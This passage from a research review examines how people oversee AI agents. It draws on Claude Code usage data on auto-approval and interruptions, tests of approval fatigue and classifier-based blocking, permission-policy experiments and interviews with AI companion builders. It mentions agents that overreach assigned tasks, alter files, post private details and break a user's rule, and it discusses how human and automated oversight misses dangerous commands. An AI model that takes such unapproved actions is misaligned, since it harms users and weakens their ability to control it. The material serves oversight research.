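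In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison group. They randomly assigned people to chatbots that remembered earlier conversations, knew their answers to a survey, or knew nothing about them, and 992 completed five daily sessions of relationship advice. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose over the sessions, and the rise did not differ significantly between groups. Repeated use can therefore make a system seem better even if it remembers nothing about the user, which is why a comparison group matters. The increases were small, at 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations per session, and asking for advice differs from delegating, so this finding doesn't explain away the DoubleAgents results.

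Greater comfort also does not necessarily mean better judgment. Long and colleagues asked participants to describe their mental models, but did not score whether they could predict the agent's next action or spot a policy that would misfire. All ten participants were aged 21 to 30, came from the researchers' university community and used generative AI every day. Half had little or no experience of coordinating people. The speakers were simulated, with personalities written by the researchers, so an email could not offend a real professor.

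Two organizers then used DoubleAgents for three real events, over periods of 4 to 12 days. They first practiced for at least two hours with simulations of people they might invite, then approved every action once the emails were going to real people. Both kept revising their policies and templates. One used the system for seminars in two terms and changed how often it followed up and how formal it sounded. This organizer also wanted to run more simulations because "real life is super complex". This supports the idea that limits need revising after the first agreement, but neither organizer tested what would happen if the agent sent emails without approval.

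Some prototype studies have run longer. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) had blind participants use a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. *Working Through Representation* (2026) followed seven experienced agent users for three months, but the researchers kept changing the prototype in response to the users' comments, so it is hard to separate changes in the users from changes in the system.

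*Voice Agents* (2026) suggests following the same users and recording changes in what the agent has stored, to see whether a corrected preference stays corrected in later sessions. The DoubleAgents lab study could not test this because a researcher checked the agent's memory before the second day. Usage records can show how people oversee an agent over hundreds of sessions without such checks, but they seldom include a user's reasons for changing a limit.

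## How oversight changes with experience: usage records from Claude Code

Claude Code's usage records show whether people approve its actions one at a time and how often they interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these records to compare new users with people who had used the agent hundreds of times, all of whom had signed up after September 19, 2025. The records cover months of ordinary work, but nobody asked the users what they were thinking.

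By default, the agent asked permission for each action. Users could turn on full auto-approve, which let it act without asking. Either way, they could interrupt the agent during a turn, which runs from when it starts working to when it stops.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
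| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users can trust an agent more and still interrupt it more often because they supervise it differently. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad action at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. With auto-approve there is no prompt, so the user has to step in while the agent is working.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns. A user who reviews each step before it runs rejects seven of the mistakes and interrupts the agent to stop the other three. After switching to auto-approve, the same user interrupts eight times and misses two mistakes. The interruption rate has more than doubled, although the user now stops fewer mistakes.

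The switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the real figures. If people interrupted at one fixed rate when approving each step and at another when auto-approving, those rates would have to be 1% and 21% of turns to produce the reported averages:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

This assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that wide is possible, but experienced users may also have become quicker to spot trouble or taken on harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests. Its post does not report separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session.

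Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Most objections come after the agent has stopped. In the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterward in 45.7%. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the 4.5% interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

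### When the agent stopped to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%).

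The first of these makes an implicit decision explicit, which is useful if the choice matters to the user. Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that the agent can partly recognize its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The two analyses may have counted different things, since an agent that stops to request a password isn't asking what the user meant.

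### Experience and expertise

The number of sessions measures a user's practice with the tool, which is different from understanding the task. In its study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic had a language model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

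Users made most of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert ones. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, there were 9% more actions per prompt for each step up the five-point expertise scale, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

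Sessions also went better for people who knew the subject. The researchers counted a session as a verified success when the model judged that the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28–33% of the time. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

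An expert who lets an agent do more per instruction may therefore be giving better instructions rather than paying less attention. But the model's ratings of expertise depended partly on who corrected whom, so a bad session could have lowered its user's rating. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it cannot show how anyone's habits changed.

### Counting conversations that nobody reads

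Usage records show what people did in their own work, without relying on memory or on a task set by a researcher. Software can count some things directly, such as uses of auto-approve, but a language model has to interpret the conversation to measure others, such as expertise or the reason for an interruption.

To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups, so they can't check a doubtful label against the conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to judge every conversation will do so even without evidence. For instance, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone prefers sitting down.

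Anthropic is also studying its own product, and benefits commercially if people let the agent do more. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish unflattering results, but they received only aggregated data. Each study used its own sample, so none could follow the same person over hundreds of sessions.

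### Why users approve 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It argued that many were doing so without reviewing the commands, and gave this as a reason for making auto mode the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Auto mode is more restrictive than full auto-approve because a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

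Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to requests because they get so many. The 97% figure alone does not establish it, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless and suited the task. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no when they could see what the agent intended. A single command is often much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files in that study, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what the command would do. Some of the 97% may therefore come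 from requests that users could not understand even if they were paying attention.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to make review worse, but the low early rate suggests that people review commands poorly even before they tire.

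The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Both percentages also measure only recall. The announcement does not say how often auto mode blocked safe commands, so we can't calculate its precision. Willison agreed that constant approval was unsafe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Trust, fatigue or easier work

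Independent survey evidence supports both trust and fatigue as explanations for the change in oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 31.8% said they stepped back once an agent had performed reliably, and 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming.

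Trust and fatigue are hard to separate because both lead people to approve more as they gain experience. After 50 harmless requests, a user can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. The difference matters when a dangerous request arrives, since a user whose trust is well founded should still notice it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline.

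*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, which found little sign that those who gave agents more freedom compensated with other checks. They approved more actions without close review and did not use more safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the finished code would not reveal, for example, that an agent had opened a file of passwords while writing it.

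Easier tasks are a less convincing explanation. Experienced users might have learned to give Claude Code only jobs it handles well, which would make auto-approve more attractive, but then they should have needed to interrupt less. Anthropic's expertise study also estimated that the value of the average session's work rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. This doesn't rule out easier tasks, because valuable work can be easy and the estimate measures change over calendar time rather than with each user's experience.

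### An average can rise when nobody changes

Cautious users may also have stopped using the agent, or used it too rarely to reach 750 sessions. In the invented example below, no user's behavior changes over time. Cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and interrupt 3% of turns, while hands-off users auto-approve 60% and interrupt 13%.

| | Cautious users | Hands-off users | Average auto-approve | Average interruptions |
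|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Still present at 750 sessions | 8 | 12 | 40% | 9% |

The averages match Anthropic's figures, although every person behaves exactly as they did on the first day. Only the mix of people has changed.

Some selection of this kind is almost certain. Anthropic published its analysis five months after the earliest sign-up date it included, so people who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and may have been unusual from the start. Wu and colleagues also found that developers varied widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

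Anthropic could check this by looking at how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50. In the invented example, they would already have auto-approved 40% of those early sessions. If the real figure was closer to 20%, those people had changed. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful, which suggests that some individuals do change. The trend therefore probably comes partly from people changing and partly from who keeps using Claude Code.

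### Pushing people out of the loop

Even if individuals do change, their oversight may be getting worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. People using an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's actions, and information arrives faster than they can review it, so they begin to approve actions by habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

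Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train or evaluate later agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favor agents that produce more such output, and those agents would be even harder to supervise.

The early steps of this argument have better support than the later ones. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper raises the training loop as a possibility but does not test it.

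Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions for review, asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's, and having them regularly work without AI. They do not want more approval prompts. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while a plan is still unfolding.

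### Whether stepping in can replace step-by-step approval

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which does not require approving every action. It takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users still monitor the agent, and advises regulators not to require approval for each step. Data from its own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these users worked for the company that makes the agent, and the model and the product were improving at the same time.

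People who see fewer prompts are not necessarily more careful with those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people using them blocked overreach at a rate 20 percentage points lower than those who approved each action.

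People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Yan's counts imply that people who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had less time to tire and more reason to be suspicious. Step-by-step approval may work reasonably well in a short task full of problems, but real use of coding agents is closer to a long session in which problems are rare.

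To step in, a user has to be watching, understand what the agent is doing and be able to stop it. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Users of other agents often could not follow the reasoning trace even when they tried.

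The interruption rate does not show whether people step in at the right moments, because it leaves out the mistakes they miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether a supervisor catches them, though they warn that employers could misuse such tests for surveillance. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in this way, but its testers were answering permission prompts. The announcement reports no such test of experienced users who auto-approve and watch, the group whose oversight Anthropic says may still be effective.

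## Knowing how an agent works and still treating it as someone: a study of AI companions

Usage records count approvals and interruptions, but they don't show what kind of thing users take an agent to be. People who build AI companions think about this a lot. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Some can now wake on a schedule, use tools and send unprompted messages, as working agents do. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (November 2026) examined the code behind such companions and interviewed people who had built their own.

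### Twelve programs and ten builders

The researchers read the code and prompts of 12 open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants (including OpenClaw), one was both, and three were components for other systems, such as memory stores. They did not run any of the programs, so the findings describe what the programs are set up to do.

AI companions and assistants share much of their machinery, including processes that run while the user is away. In the companion pulse, a timer prompts the language model to choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user and resting. Even if the model rests, pulse saves a note about the interval and includes it in later prompts, so the companion may tell the user how it spent the time. The assistant Sentient can use such time to merge duplicate records about the user.

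The programs also respond differently when a user turns down an offer or an invitation.

| Program | Type | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | Code makes the next invitation to play a game wait longer |
| Leon | Assistant | A model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and code then makes similar suggestions rarer |
| GAIA | Assistant | A prompt tells the model not to repeat the offer |
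| Miru | Companion | The model can write the user's response into its account of the relationship |

A user could not tell these apart from the conversation.

The researchers interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had posted on social media about companions they had built or modified. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner and one as a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted from three months to two years. The companions ran on general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, to which the women had added memory files, timers and tools. Seven had set up scheduled wake-ups, and nine had given the agent ways to act on files, services or devices. Six had never programmed before. The researchers did not independently check the women's accounts of their systems.

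### A programmed wake-up and an unprogrammed choice

One participant, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website, though she had not asked it to. She took this as an attempt to find out what had drawn her to the school, and it moved her that something she had put aside "mattered so much to him".

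The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the behavior would change how she felt. She said it wouldn't. A program had woken the agent, but she saw what it did next as "something he decided at that moment".

P10 was right about the timer and that nobody had told the agent to visit that website. The language model chose the site based on its prompt, which presumably included some record of her remark. She also believed that the agent searched because the school mattered to it, but an interview cannot test that interpretation. A model started with a web browser, no assigned task and a file of details about one person may well look up one of those details.

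Feng and colleagues conclude that people see autonomy where the setup leaves a decision to the model. Other participants also combined this impression of autonomy with technical knowledge. One said she knew that AI had no consciousness, yet her agent felt "more like a being with a soul and consciousness". Another valued her agent's independent personality but acknowledged that it might be simulated.

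A better explanation of how the agent works might not change any of this. P10 already knew how her agent woke up, unlike the newcomers who misread Operator's Take Over button and needed only to learn what it was for. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) discusses the philosophical argument that a mechanistic description of a system discredits claims that it has beliefs and desires. Whatever that argument's merits as philosophy, it does not describe how these women thought. Correcting a user's mental model can change what they expect an agent to do without ending their sense that it has intentions.

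The interviews show that people can know how a companion works and still treat it as someone, but not how often this happens. The researchers looked for people with lasting relationships, so the study probably missed anyone who lost interest in a companion after building its timer. The researchers also did not test how well participants understood language models beyond the parts the participants had set up.

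*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem with a randomized experiment. In it, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The machine video explained how the models generate text. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

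Ratings averaged 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups combined. The machine video did not lower ratings. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since they averaged 1.62 outside the companion group, but ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 4.47 and could easily have fallen. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later replicated the effect of the companion video.

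Describing a model differently does not always change how people see it, however. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people read news stories with either human-like or computational metaphors, and found no difference in the mental capacities they attributed to language models.

### Limits, breakdowns and blame

Participants who saw their agents as partners still set limits for them. P6 let her agent order takeout but required it to get her confirmation before spending money. P9 let her agent write what it liked in its diary, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise the post. P10 did not want to give her agent a camera, even one that kept all its images on her own equipment, because she wanted to look her best in front of the agent. Her reason makes sense only if she thinks of the agent as someone who would see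 her.

Respect for the agent could also lead people to let it do more. P10 went to considerable trouble to connect an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, though it used the account only a few times. Feng and colleagues point out that those letters went to real people. P3 deleted much of her system prompt after her agent complained that it was too controlling, and P10 said she might reconsider the camera if her agent made a strong request. The researchers consider neither response harmful in itself, but they worry about companions designed to make such requests persuasive.

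When something went wrong, participants repaired the system, restricted it or used it less. P1 restricted her agent to read-only access after it changed files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. After P7's agent kept choosing the wrong tool, she tried different prompts and fewer tools, then gave up and used GPT more. P2 suspected that changes to the underlying model had altered her agent's personality, and eventually stopped using the system for a while.

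The study does not report participants formally blaming the agent, its developers or themselves. P6 came closest to excusing her agent. She felt hurt when it failed to remember her, but regarded this as an engineering problem and said, "He himself isn't like that." P10, by contrast, credited her agent for its search. Because these accounts come from two different people, they only hint at a pattern. A person who did both would treat good behavior as evidence of the agent's character and failures only as evidence about the software, so her trust could rise however the agent behaved.

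Feng and colleagues argue that accountability for a companion's behavior has to depend on who chose the settings behind it. Developers write the defaults, users change some of them, and the model determines the rest. For example, the dylan-heartbeat component sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker for silence. A user who gets an unwanted message might conclude that the companion missed her, when a developer had made sending the default.

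The researchers therefore want users to be able to see which limits code enforces and which are only instructions. They think users should be free to leave an agent's diary unread, but able to inspect and correct records about themselves and actions that affect other people. They note that California's law on companion chatbots focuses largely on telling users that they are talking to an AI, which all ten participants already knew.

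### Measuring the intentional stance

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire called InStance to measure how far people take Dennett's stance toward a robot. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards, leans toward its opponent's cards while he looks away, and then sits back. People see two descriptions, that iCub was trying to cheat or that it was unbalanced for a moment, and move a slider toward the one they find more plausible. A score of 0 is fully mechanical, 100 is fully mental, and a person's result is the average over all the scenarios.

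The 106 Italian speakers who completed it scored 40.7 on average, a slight lean toward mechanical descriptions. Averages for single scenarios ranged from 10 to 78, so answers depended heavily on the situation. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 27 averaged above 50. Their individual answers tended toward the ends of the slider, so a middling average usually reflected a mix of firm answers rather than uncertainty. Familiarity with robots made no detectable difference, but only 17 people had any experience of them.

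Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, later validated the task's structure in two further studies. Researchers do not appear to have used InStance with language models, and its photographs of a robot looking and grasping would not suit software without a body. Studies of language models have asked people to rate mental capacities, as Chen and colleagues did, or to predict what a model will understand. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, gave 327 people scenarios in which someone spoke to ChatGPT, along with information showing whether the speaker was sarcastic. Participants wrongly expected ChatGPT to detect the sarcasm.

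InStance would not measure P10's view well, because its slider puts the mechanical and mental descriptions at opposite ends and she accepted both. If she left the slider in the middle, she would get the same score as someone who had no idea which description fit. Rating each description separately would distinguish the two responses.

An interview could also reveal which part of the process she credited to the agent. But ten interviews give no measure to compare across groups or track over time, and the answers depend on what the interviewer raises. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a review of methods, notes that scenario-based surveys capture a considered judgment of behavior rather than a direct reaction to it. An interview about a past event has much the same weakness.

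Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that InStance captures only half of the intentional stance because it leaves out the assumption that the system will act rationally on its beliefs and desires. Someone could think that a robot vacuum wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen, yet expect it to go the wrong way. Choosing a mental description also doesn't show whether a person believes it or is just treating the robot as if the description were true.

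The missing half, prediction, is probably the more important one for delegation, because a user who lets an agent order dinner has to predict what it will buy. Datteri suggests adapting an experiment in which 12-month-old infants watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a goal. When the obstacle was removed, they were more surprised if the ball still curved than if it went straight, which suggests they expected it to take the sensible route. Researchers could similarly change an agent's circumstances and ask users what it will do next.

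### Should an agent talk about what it wants?

Designers can choose how much an agent describes itself in terms of beliefs and intentions. The argument for using such terms is that, as Marchesi and colleagues point out, people find them easy to use, even for a machine they don't believe has a mind.

Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a simulated wheeled robot whose language model can describe its behavior in mental, goal-based or mechanical terms. When they sent it to the wellness shelf in a bookshop, the mental version said it believed it knew where it was going, while the mechanical version listed velocity commands. A customer who wanted a different shelf could correct the mental version much more easily, but this advantage is untested because the paper reports no trial with participants.

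The sample conversations also show that reports in either vocabulary can be inaccurate. When told that it looked dirty, the robot replied that it seemed to need a wash, though its described internal state included nothing about dirt. The mechanical version gave two numbers as velocities, but the mental version had given the same numbers as the shelf's coordinates.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) accepts that a reasonable description can include intentional terms but asks researchers to justify them. To say that a system deceived someone, for example, they should show that it kept an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false one. By a similar standard, OpenClaw claimed more than anyone had established when it said that it remembered Summer Yue's rule and violated it.

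Predictions can also fail because people apply the stance to the wrong thing. The forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* notes that the stance could apply to a single chat, a model or an instance of a model, among other things. Five of the ten companion builders kept one persona running across several models. A user who predicts from that persona's character may be wrong once a different model produces its words.

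Critics of human-like presentation worry that it leads to misplaced trust and blurs responsibility. Conversation alone encourages people to see an agent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites evidence that even infants infer agency from communication, including an experiment in which a furry box beeped back when someone spoke to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, that does not show the model means anything by them.

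The evidence about trust is more complicated than the criticism suggests. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, trust in language models' output averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. In the follow-up, people answered factual questions using prepared responses from a fictional model. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory responses. Explaining how the models work seems to have made people more alert to bad answers, even though it did not reduce the mental capacities they attributed to them.

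These experiments did not measure whether people grant an agent more permissions, though, which is different from believing its answers. The companion builders who gave their agents more freedom out of respect better illustrate the risk that matters in delegation. Intentional language seems easiest to defend when an agent describes its current goal and next step, because the user can soon check both. It is much harder to defend when an agent describes its needs, or promises to respect a limit that nothing in the software enforces.

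### Scoring how intentional an agent seems

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring the agent instead of the user. Chiappetta and Mahari define functional intentionality as a pattern of behavior like that of someone acting on purpose, without claiming that the system is conscious. They argue that developers control much of it through choices about memory, planning and tools, and should decide how much of it a system needs.

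Their Functional Intentionality Test scores an agent from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The average score determines the agent's level, also from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for more oversight. Level 3, for instance, covers averages from 3.0 to just under 3.6. A hypothetical legal assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0. At that level, they suggest requiring a lawyer's approval for key clauses and limiting what the assistant carries over between drafts.

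The average can hide the difference that matters most to a user. The scores below are invented.

| Dimension | Companion that acts on a timer | Contract checker that waits for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: keeps to a stable objective | 2 | 3 |
| Foresight: anticipates consequences | 1 | 4 |
| Volition: starts things unprompted | 4 | 0 |
| Temporal commitment: persists over time and through interruptions | 4 | 2 |
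| Coherence: steps and explanations fit together | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both agents are at level 2, although one acts while its user is asleep and the other never acts unless asked. The overall level is less useful than Chiappetta and Mahari's recommendation to set restrictions based on the separate dimensions, such as limiting self-initiated actions when volition is high and foresight is low.

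They present the test as an unvalidated proposal, with provisional thresholds and no evidence that different raters would agree. It also cannot replace asking users, because Chen and colleagues found that just showing people a video changed the mental capacities they attributed to language models. A developer could also lower an agent's score by shortening its memory and still sell it as a friend.
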